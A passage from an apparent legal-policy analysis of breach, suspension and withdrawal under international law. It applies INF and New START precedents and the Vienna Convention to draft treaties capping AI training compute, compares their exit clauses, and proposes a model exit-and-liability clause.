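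On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach, meaning a breach serious enough to let the other side stop performing, and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension the same day. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) cites customary law as the basis for the US suspension and the treaty's exit clause as the basis for the withdrawal. As PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* pointed out, suspension meant that the United States could test banned missiles without waiting for the six months to end. But its first such test came on 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty had ended.

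### What became of Russia's alleged breach

If the United States was right about the 9M729, Russia broke the treaty by testing and producing the missile, and was in continuing breach for as long as it kept the missiles, until the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. After that date the United States could have claimed their destruction only as restitution, and it does not appear to have done so. President Trump had said the treaty could be saved only if Russia destroyed the missiles. Leone's *U.S., Russia Withdraw From INF Treaty* quotes Secretary of State Mike Pompeo calling Russia "solely responsible for the treaty's demise" when it let the deadline pass.

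The United States had good reasons not to bring a claim against Russia. No court had jurisdiction, and a claim would have prompted Russia to bring its own over the drones and the Romanian launchers. The United States also wanted missiles of this type and had already announced that it would develop them. After seven years without a claim, Russia could now more easily argue that the United States had dropped the matter.

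On 4 August 2025, Russia cancelled a voluntary moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Its INF obligations had ended six years earlier, though the 2025 statement is sometimes mistaken for their end. Putin had promised in 2019 not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The Foreign Ministry said the conditions for the moratorium "have disappeared" because American missiles were on their way to Europe and the Asia-Pacific, the Kyiv Independent reported. The United States had sent a launcher able to fire such missiles to the Philippines in 2024. On Putin's original wording, that would have released Russia in Asia but not in Europe. Russia was the only judge of whether its condition had been met. If State A promised, after leaving, to keep its model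 switched off while others respected the cap, it too would be the only judge of whether they were doing so.

### Suspending New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each 18 inspections a year. The two governments agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. On 8 August 2022 the United States announced that it would resume them, and the next day Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission and then refused to set a new date. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that the State Department found Russia in breach on both points in January 2023. Russia's last declaration, from September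 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, so two undeclared warheads would have put it over the limit.

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. As legal grounds, the Russian Foreign Ministry alleged a material breach by the United States, partly over how the Americans counted their weapons. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, saying that Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in the war in Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

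New START had an exit clause but no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* observes. Russia's suspension could still be lawful, because general international law allows a state to suspend a treaty over the other side's material breach even if the treaty has no suspension clause. Its legality depended on whether the United States had committed such a breach. The United States denied that it had and called the suspension "legally invalid", so in its view each notification Russia failed to send was a further breach.

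The United States responded with countermeasures. In March 2023 it withheld the twice-yearly data on its forces that it owed Russia, although it published the totals in May. In June it stopped sending day-to-day notifications. American officials said these steps were proportionate, reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance. They accepted that the treaty still bound the United States, which could have undone the measures in a day by sending the data.

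New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the single five-year extension it allowed. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), Russia complained that it had received no formal answer and considered both sides "no longer bound by any obligations". That is correct for the period after expiry, but if the suspension was invalid, Russia had also unlawfully refused inspections for three and a half years, and the expiry did not make those refusals lawful. Trump said that New START was being "grossly violated" but asked for a better treaty, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Reparation would have been hard to devise in any case, since nobody can now inspect a missile base as it was in 2024.

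The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said that Russia and the U.S. both saw a need for talks soon, but it doubted that they could extend the limits informally (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but agreed on no limits. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that he saw no basis for expecting negotiations soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares* (2026).

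### Who may suspend or end a treaty over a breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Read literally, the second part depends on the importance of the provision and not on the size of the violation, so a training run 1% over a compute cap would qualify. Paperwork violations would be harder to classify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval for those above 10²². A laboratory that failed to ask for approval might have broken an essential provision or only a procedural one.

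In a two-party treaty, a material breach entitles the injured party to end the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. If there are more parties, Article 60 gives them different rights:

| Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone |
| One party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the offender |
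| Any party except the offender, if one party's breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend the treaty for itself, towards everyone |

The right in the last row is the one that matters, because a right to suspend a compute cap towards the offender alone would be useless. A state that trains a large model above the cap exceeds it towards every party at once. The right in the last row uses the same test that lets every party to a disarmament treaty claim as an injured state, and a compute cap should normally meet that test.

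By 2019, even the INF Treaty had more than two parties, because other successors of the Soviet Union, including Ukraine and Kazakhstan, had also become parties. The United States had no complaint against them, so it would have needed the right in the last row to suspend the treaty towards them too.

A single party cannot use Article 60 to leave a treaty with many members. It can suspend its obligations, but to leave permanently it needs an exit clause or the others' consent.

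A state must also follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties of its claim, the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, either side can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. The article is unclear on whether a party may suspend the treaty in the meantime, and lawyers disagree.

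Governments have acted faster than this procedure provides for. The United States waited 60 days in the INF case, and Russia took a week in 2023 to turn Putin's announcement into law. It is uncertain how much of Article 65 binds the United States and other non-parties as custom. The ICJ considered the point in its 1997 *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* judgment on the Danube dams. Hungary had given Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was terminating their treaty. The court held that the articles on procedure at least generally reflect customary law and rest on a duty to act in good faith, and it found Hungary's notice premature.

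### When circumstances change

Hungary had also argued that the world had changed since it signed the treaty in 1977. Communism had collapsed, the dams had become less profitable, and environmental science and law had advanced. Article 62 allows a state to rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

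The court rejected each of Hungary's reasons. It found that the political systems of the 1970s were not closely enough connected with the treaty's purpose. The fall in profitability was too small to transform what the parties had to do. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had provisions for taking it into account. Article 62 is worded as a rule against invoking changed circumstances, with a few exceptions, and the judges concluded from this that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. One of the rare successes came the next year, when the European Union's court upheld a decision to suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia because of the war there.

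Russia's argument over New START looks weak by this standard. Its duty to admit inspectors and report warheads was the same as in 2010, even though its relations with the United States had collapsed. Article 62 also stops a state from relying on a change caused by its own breach of an obligation to another party. The United States could argue that Russia caused the change by invading Ukraine, which violated the ban on the use of force, an obligation Russia owes to every member of the United Nations.

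Finke suggests that a compute cap might meet the conditions of Article 62 if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. In the INF case, the White House (2019) complained that China and Iran, which the treaty did not cover, each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned range. But the formal notice cited Russia's non-compliance, and the United States left under the treaty's exit clause, which required much less than Article 62 would have.

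Finke's example would probably fail on two counts. The cap obliges State A not to train above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an outsider catching up makes it more dangerous to comply but doesn't change that duty. The parties would also struggle to claim that they had not foreseen an outsider. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of this risk, and Scher and colleagues warn that a deal between the United States and China alone would be undermined by the next closest country, probably within a couple of years. Negotiators who read either work would have foreseen the problem. They could still help a future claimant by stating in the treaty that the parties' consent depends on no outsider training above the cap, but it would be simpler to make such training an express ground for suspension.

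### State A's claim that a rival went first

Suppose the other members question State A over the summer. A replies that another member, State B, secretly trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP the previous autumn, and that A was only catching up.

Even if this is true, it does not excuse A's run. A breach by B gives the other parties a ground for suspending the treaty, but the cap still binds A until A invokes that ground. If A had known of B's run by the end of September, it could have notified the other parties on 1 October and, if nobody objected, suspended the cap and started its run on 1 January. B would have objected, but A did not notify anyone at all. Article 65 lets a state raise its claim for the first time in reply to an accusation, so A has not lost the right to suspend. However, a suspension announced in the summer frees A only from then on, so it does not cover the run in the spring.

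Greece tried a similar defence before the ICJ in 2011. It had promised North Macedonia, as the country is now called, not to obstruct its entry into international organisations under a provisional name, but in 2008 it opposed the country's admission to NATO. Greece argued that North Macedonia had broken their agreement first. The court found only one such breach, an army unit's use of a forbidden symbol, which had stopped in 2004. Greece had not shown that its opposition in 2008 was a response to that breach. A's secrecy would cause it the same problem, because a government that never mentioned B's run at the time will struggle to prove that it was responding to that run.

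A could cite a 1937 case in which the ICJ's predecessor declined to condemn Belgium over a canal lock when the Netherlands, which had brought the complaint, operated the same kind of lock. This precedent might prevent B from claiming against A, but the members that kept to the cap had no part in B's breach and can still claim from both.

A also cannot use B's breach to justify suspending the treaty if B trained its model only after discovering A's. In the Danube case, the court held that Hungary had prejudiced its right to end the treaty because Czechoslovakia's breach followed from Hungary's own. It also refused to treat the treaty as finished merely because both sides had broken it. The two states owed each other compensation, and the judges suggested that they might settle by cancelling their financial claims against each other. A and B could do the same, but that would not cancel what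 they owed anyone else.

A would also have to prove that B's run took place and that it exceeded the cap. A highly capable model is weak evidence, because better data or algorithms could have produced it with less computing. Satellite images might show that a data centre of 100,000 chips drew full power for 87 days, about the time such a run would take, but the same chips could have drawn as much power while serving customers. Training logs, purchase records or an engineer's testimony would be far stronger, though publishing them might expose A's spies. Since 1949 the ICJ has allowed a state to rely more freely on indirect evidence when its opponent controls the territory where the direct evidence lies, provided that the indirect evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. B's refusal to let inspectors see its logs would help A's case but not prove it.

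A also could not call its run a countermeasure, because a secret run puts no pressure on B and this one wronged every other party to the cap. A's position would be much better if it had acted as the United States did over New START. It could have openly accused B and withheld its own training records from B alone, while still keeping to the cap. This assumes that the treaty entitles each member to receive the records directly. A could reverse this step by sending the records once B complied, but it could not reverse the training of a model.

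### How easy should it be to leave after a breach?

In 2019 Trump argued that the United States could not be the only country bound by the INF Treaty. That argument would apply more strongly to AI. If a member discovered B's model and had to give six months' notice before starting its own 87-day training run, it would need nearly nine months to match the model. If it could suspend its obligations immediately, it would need about three. This would cut B's expected lead by two-thirds, which might make cheating less attractive.

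But this kind of deterrence works only if the cheating state wants the others to stay bound, and by 2019 it was far from clear that Russia did. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* notes that both Russia and the United States resented a treaty that did not bind China. A state in that position can cheat, wait for its rival to leave, and then blame the rival for the treaty's collapse, much as the Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the United States.

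Making exit easy also gives countries a reason to accuse each other of breaches. The White House cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings over the 9M729 missile, and the two governments never agreed on the facts. If an accusation had been enough to release either side from the treaty, Russia could have left by claiming that American drones violated it. In a compute treaty with many members, one plausible accusation could let all of them suspend at once, including those already looking for a reason to do so.

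Another objection depends on why the members wanted a cap. A second large model may restore the balance if they fear that a rival will gain a military advantage, but it adds to the danger if they fear losing control of very capable AI, as Scher and colleagues do. Article 60 forbids states to answer a breach by suspending rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties, since the victims would not be the ones who broke the treaty. It also lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so negotiators could rule out suspending the cap. They should then give the members that comply some other protection. Finke mentions a proposal in which the members collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. That would stop B instead of releasing everyone else from the cap, but the technology would have to be in place before the breach.

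If members keep a right to suspend, it should depend on a finding by the treaty's commission, which should have a short deadline so that B cannot benefit from delay. The 60 days that the United States gave Russia would be too long without safeguards, because 100,000 chips could perform another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, twice the cap. B would therefore have to switch off its chips or open them to inspectors while the commission decides. If B refuses, the others should be able to suspend at once.

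## Draft treaties that cap training compute: what their exit clauses do and omit

No government has written a treaty that caps training compute, but researchers have drafted some, and three of those drafts include exit terms. Scher and colleagues worry about the departing state and would take away its chips before it leaves. Finke is more concerned about countries that never joined, and wants members to be able to leave quickly if a non-member catches up. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has an exit clause much like those in the nuclear treaties. None of the three settles what a departing state owes for breaches it has already committed.

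### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

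A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to keep anyone from improving existing models much. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not realistically stop people from using them. State A's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 500 times the main limit and would exceed that limit about seven hours after starting.

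Members would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A technical body would monitor the facilities under an Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China and could act only if all its members agreed.

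### What a leaver would have to give up

Under Article XV of MIRI's draft treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same test, but MIRI's draft does not require the withdrawing party to say what the events were. The party must give the technical body 12 months' notice.

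During those months, the withdrawing state must help the technical body and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

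Other articles address the risk of withdrawal before any member gives notice. Members need the Council's approval to buy chipmaking equipment, and the Council must consider the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. The Council may also limit how many AI chips are made worldwide each year, so that no state can stockpile them and then leave.

State A could remove the hardware in 12 months. Its 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, so it would have to remove about 34 servers a day. But the draft sets no timetable within those 12 months, so A could keep most of the chips running until the last few weeks. The technical body could order chips shut down earlier only if it could no longer verify what they were doing.

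Losing the chipmaking equipment might hurt more, because the factories that make AI chips use some of the same processes for smartphone chips. A country with a large chip industry could lose much of it by leaving, which gives its government a strong reason to stay in the agreement and cheat. The Council can also amend the agreement without the consent of smaller members, so a smaller member that objected to a new rule would have to accept it or give up its chips.

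A withdrawing state could also leave and keep its chips. Article XV requires cooperation during the notice period but does not make certification a condition of leaving. On the usual reading of such clauses, a state that refused to cooperate would breach the agreement but still be out after 12 months. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a precedent for delaying withdrawal. Finke points out that a state in an armed conflict when its 12 months' notice ends remains bound by that treaty until the conflict is over.

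Critics of MIRI's exit terms think it unrealistic to expect a superpower to give another body power that it could never take back. One drafter has replied that he has little confidence in the particular terms because he lacks expertise in the subject, but that he expects the wider incentives to keep states in. Members could get chips to run existing models, while an outsider would either get none or risk having members disrupt its AI work.

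That answer is reasonable for a country that imports its chips, but much less persuasive for the United States, where most AI chips are designed, or for China, which is building its own supply chain. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". The exit clause on the If Anyone Builds It website has one useful difference: it puts an international agency in charge of removing the chips and does not mention the Council, so neither superpower would have an obvious way to block the removal of its own chips.

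### Penalties that the accused can veto

Under Article XI, a state that receives a complaint about a suspected breach must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the Council can decide whether there was a violation. It may then impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which can include military force.

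This would be far faster than any of the court cases over expired obligations. But a finding of violation seems to need consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused state from the vote. If State A were the United States or China, it could block the finding against itself. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that those two countries may remain the Council's only members, in which case the procedure could be used against every state except the two most able to break the limits.

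Every penalty on the list is meant to prevent further dangerous activity, and none compensates the members that kept to the limits. Taking State A's chips would stop its next training run but would not repay a laboratory that had lost customers to State A's model. General international law still entitles the other members to reparation, but the agreement has no provisions to help them claim it.

The other members would also have no court to take a dispute to. The commentary on Article XI notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its members to refer disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft has no similar provision. If the Council deadlocked, the other members would have no further step to take under Article XI.

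Article XI does not cover breaches discovered after a state has left, because it covers only complaints by one party about "another Party". If an engineer leaks logs of State A's breach a month after A has left, A is no longer a party, so nobody can start the procedure. The draft also requires a state that discovers an oversized run to report and halt it, but that duty binds only parties and has little effect once the run has finished.

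Only Article XII, on Protective Actions, expressly continues to apply to a state that has left. State A could argue, as it could under a clause that preserves only pending matters, that the negotiators meant everything else to lapse, including claims for breaches committed before it left. A sentence added to Article XV would rule out this argument.

### Force against a state outside the agreement

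Article XII lets a party act if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence or is about to. The article applies to members, former members and countries that never joined. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, must not be a pretext for conquest or regime change, and must end once the threat is gone. The party must also publish a statement of what it is attacking and when it will stop.

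The parties promise not to treat such an action as aggression or to retaliate for it. This promise does not bind states outside the agreement, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The same rule creates a problem for the wording of Article XII, which refers to activities "in violation of" the agreement's limits, since a country that never accepted those limits cannot violate them.

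The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its 2025 model R1. If the presumption applies to countries outside the treaty, one that trained an equivalent model would meet the first condition for being attacked, although the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

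Unlike a state that never joined, a state that has left once accepted Article XV, which provides that it stays subject to Protective Actions after withdrawal. Article 70 allows a treaty to impose duties that continue after an exit. The other parties could therefore argue that the state agreed in advance to an attack. Turkey relied on a broadly similar treaty clause when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether that clause allowed force. Consent that a state gave years earlier and has since tried to withdraw looks like a poor basis for bombing it, though it would be a better basis for inspections or for seizing chips held abroad.

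Without consent, the attackers would need another justification. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that superintelligence may develop too fast for states to wait. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", though many governments accept that a state may also act just before one. The usual test comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be instant and overwhelming, leaving no choice of means. A training run that might produce a dangerous system in several months doesn't meet that test.

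The nearest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor that it believed would one day supply material for nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. If State A's former partners destroyed its data centre too early, they might therefore owe A reparation, separately from anything A owed them.

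One could argue that a state should be able to act at the last moment when action can still work, because these rules assume a victim who survives the first attack, and nobody might survive an uncontrolled superintelligence. The argument has some force, but accepting it would let a government attack based on its own forecast about a technology that experts disagree on. An accident is also not an armed attack, because the state training the model may not intend to harm anyone. A state in grave and imminent peril can sometimes plead necessity to excuse a breach of international law, but the Commission's articles do not allow that plea to excuse aggression.

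MIRI describes Article XII as acknowledging a right that states already have. If so, the article adds some useful procedure, but if states lack that right, a treaty cannot create it against states that are not party to it. The examples in the commentary do not establish whether the right exists. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which show what states are willing to do rather than what the law allows. They also cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Security Council imposed those under its own powers.

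The Security Council could also authorise force against a state that had left. If the United States and China had founded the AI agreement and both wanted to stop a smaller country that had left it, they would have a fair chance of getting the necessary votes.

### Finke's shorter notice period

Finke considers a compute cap between China and the members of NATO, in which no party has the technical means to halt another's AI development. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on its conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

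A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on one scenario, in which a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The record for building a frontier data centre is four months, though the shortest schedule for a planned site of a gigawatt or more is 12 months. If members gave notice when construction began, they would be free to exceed the cap by the time the newcomer could reach it.

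The calculation holds only if the members notice the construction at once. If their intelligence services took two months to find the site, the newcomer could start training two months before the members were free of the cap. The delay might not set them back much, because they could already train up to the cap. Finke also notes that a good system for tracking chips would give earlier warning, which would weaken the case for such a short period.

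Members would be much less protected against each other. State A already has its data centre, so its partners would get no warning from seeing one built. They would also have only about 120 days to demand that A end a continuing breach. Even if they filed at the International Court of Justice on the day of A's notice, and the Court issued interim orders as quickly as it did in the humanitarian sanctions case, about 40 of those days would be left.

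Finke would leave out the exit clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. The naval treaty is an odd example, since it had an exit clause and Japan used it. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs. A government that could not lawfully leave might feel it had too little control. But its partners would still have the right to demand compliance until the five years were up.

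The agreement's end date could also prevent enforcement. If State A starts its 145-day run five months before the agreement expires, the run ends a few days before the cap does. The obligation would then expire before any tribunal could enforce it, as France's obligation over the agents on Hao did. Finke's proposal is mainly about when to relax the limits and does not discuss how anyone would claim reparation.

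Finke's proposal and MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, use the same test of extraordinary events for nearly opposite purposes. Under Finke's proposal, a member threatened by an outsider can leave to train larger models. Under MIRI's draft, a member that left would lose its chips and could train hardly anything, so it would have to rely on the other members to stop the outsider. MIRI's approach suits governments that think any superintelligence would be fatal, whoever built it. Few governments would accept it if they mainly feared that a rival would get ahead.

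### An earlier draft with a wider ban

Miotti's 2023 text also sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it requires members to ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the cap. A state that kept a forbidden model would therefore be in continuing breach until its exit took effect. This is stronger than the MIRI draft, which expressly limits training and deployment but has no general ban on possessing a model above its cap.

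The draft treaty's exit terms are close to those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: a withdrawing state must give six months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The terms set no conditions on hardware. The parties must try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no court has jurisdiction in advance. The treaty leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

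Its definition of FLOP might even let State A deny the breach. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers stored in 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Read literally, the cap would exclude most of the operations in State A's run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting every operation, either in the developer's format or as its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

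### How much notice treaties require

Notice periods in arms-control treaties are mostly between three and six months, while the environmental treaties usually require a year.

| Treaty or draft | Notice | Other conditions on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | One party's notice ends the treaty for all |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | State the extraordinary events |
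| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | State the extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | State the extraordinary events |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 months | State the extraordinary events |
| START I (1991) | 6 months | State the extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | State the extraordinary events |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
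| New START (2010) | 3 months | State the extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Exit waits for the end of any armed conflict |
| Miotti | 6 months | State the extraordinary events |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Give up chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Finke | 4 months | Extraordinary events |

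Finke's appendix lists the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires three. Finke also cites a survey of 86 international agreements in which a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

### What notice can do while the chips stay in place

Whether any of these periods is long enough for a compute cap depends mostly on how many chips the withdrawing state keeps. The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the chips' combined speed. Scher and colleagues assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers and get half of an H100's peak speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. At that speed, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 chips would take just under three hours.

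| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

The last column uses the cap in State A's treaty. State A needed 29 days to reach it because its chips ran more slowly, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

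On these figures, notice alone does nothing to slow a state that keeps its chips. State A could give 12 months' notice and still reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP three hours after leaving. Reaching the limit would not mean that State A had built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with current methods, but nobody knows how far above it the danger begins.

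The notice period gives the other parties time to act. They can take inventories, collect training logs, file a claim while the court still has jurisdiction, and try to persuade the leaving state to stay. Most importantly, they can remove chips from the leaving state. If they want it to need at least a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, they can let it keep about 32 chips. For State A's higher cap, the number would be about 3,200.

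The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up only clusters of more than 16 chips. A state with 63 separate sets of 16 could keep them all and, after leaving, connect them into a cluster of about 1,000 chips, which could reach the limit in under 12 days. The removal clause should cover all AI chips in the country above a small total, however they are grouped.

The allowance would have to shrink as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a limit of 32 chips ensured a year's delay at the start of the notice period, the limit would have to be about 11 by the end to ensure the same delay. Over Finke's five years the factor would be 243, and a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below MIRI's threshold for monitoring.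 MIRI's draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but a state that had left could resume that research at once.

Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if the existing chips and the whole supply chain, including the machines that make chips, were gone. That estimate assumes nobody sells it replacements, but other chipmaking countries might not have joined the treaty and could sell them. Even so, removing hardware would delay a leaver far more than any plausible notice period.

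### Off-switches, licences and hardware held abroad

A state that intends to break its promises will not give up its chips voluntarily. Scher and colleagues mention three mechanisms that would need less cooperation at the time of exit, but Article XV includes none of them.

The United States and China could install off-switches in each other's chip clusters that would shut them down permanently. A working switch would take effect within minutes and without an air strike. But each government would worry that a hacker might trigger it, or that the other government might use it in an unrelated crisis. A country that relied on AI in its hospitals and power grid would give its main rival a powerful weapon. A country leaving the treaty would also have its whole notice period to find and remove the switches.

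A less dramatic option would be for manufacturers to build a lock into each chip that stopped it working unless several members regularly renewed its licence. Members could then stop the chips by doing nothing, whereas an off-switch depends on a signal getting through. The licences would have to be short. If State A renewed a 30-day licence the day before leaving, its 100,000 chips could still perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at MIRI's assumed speed. Licensing a number of operations instead of days might work better, but each chip would then need a counter that its owner could not reset.

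Neither mechanism is ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal security features for chips, and think retrofitting existing chips might take one or two. The estimate concerns governments that would tamper secretly and fear being caught. A government that has announced its exit has much less to fear from discovery and can have its best engineers take the chips apart openly, so the security features would have to withstand a harder attack than the estimate covers.

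The third mechanism is to keep important AI hardware in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the state that owns it withdrew. This needs no new technology, and a state cannot tamper with chips held abroad. The treaty would have to give the host country a clear right to seize the chips, because otherwise the withdrawing state could claim them as its lawful property. The host would also need protection, because a great power that wanted its chips back might threaten it. The United States and China are very unlikely to agree to keep their military computing abroad.

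For most members, keeping hardware abroad seems the best of these options, and licences could be added as the technology matures. For the two largest powers, licences that both must renew look more acceptable than off-switches, because neither side could do sudden permanent damage. None of these mechanisms would recover weights that a departing member had already copied.

### A model exit-and-liability clause

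The following clause combines the useful parts of the drafts and fills the gaps in them and in the older treaties. The commission it refers to is the treaty's own enforcement body.

| Clause | Gap it fills |
|---|---|
| A party may leave on 12 months' written notice to all the others, with reasons. It may cancel the notice but not suspend it. | MIRI's draft requires no reasons, and North Korea claimed it could revive an old notice and leave in a day. |
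| The notice period stops running while the commission finds the party in breach. The commission must rule within 60 days of a complaint, and the accused party has no vote. | France's obligation expired before a tribunal could enforce it. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could veto findings against themselves. |
| From the day of its notice, the party may use its AI chips only to run existing models, under inspection. Within six months it must move them abroad or disable them, apart from a small total that the commission sets. | MIRI's draft has no timetable for removal and leaves out small clusters. The other drafts let the leaver keep everything. |
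| The exit takes effect only when the commission certifies that the party has done this. If the commission does not decide within 30 days, the tribunal decides. | Under MIRI's draft, a state can refuse to cooperate and still leave. |
| The party remains responsible for every breach before its exit, whenever the others discover it. They may bring claims for five years afterwards. | MIRI's complaints procedure covers only current parties, and none of the three drafts preserves old claims. |
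| Before leaving, the party must deposit its training records for its whole time as a member. | The duty to admit inspectors normally ends with membership, and Canada left before its final Kyoto reports were due. |
| A party that exceeded the cap must pay at least twice the market cost of the excess computing, and more if the others prove a greater loss. | None of the drafts provides for reparation, and a lost strategic lead has no market price. |
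| Duties concerning a model made in breach continue after the exit. | A leaver can keep the model when its other obligations end. |
| A tribunal decides disputes under a separate agreement, which stays in force for the leaver until all claims made within the five years are settled. | None of the drafts gives a court jurisdiction. |
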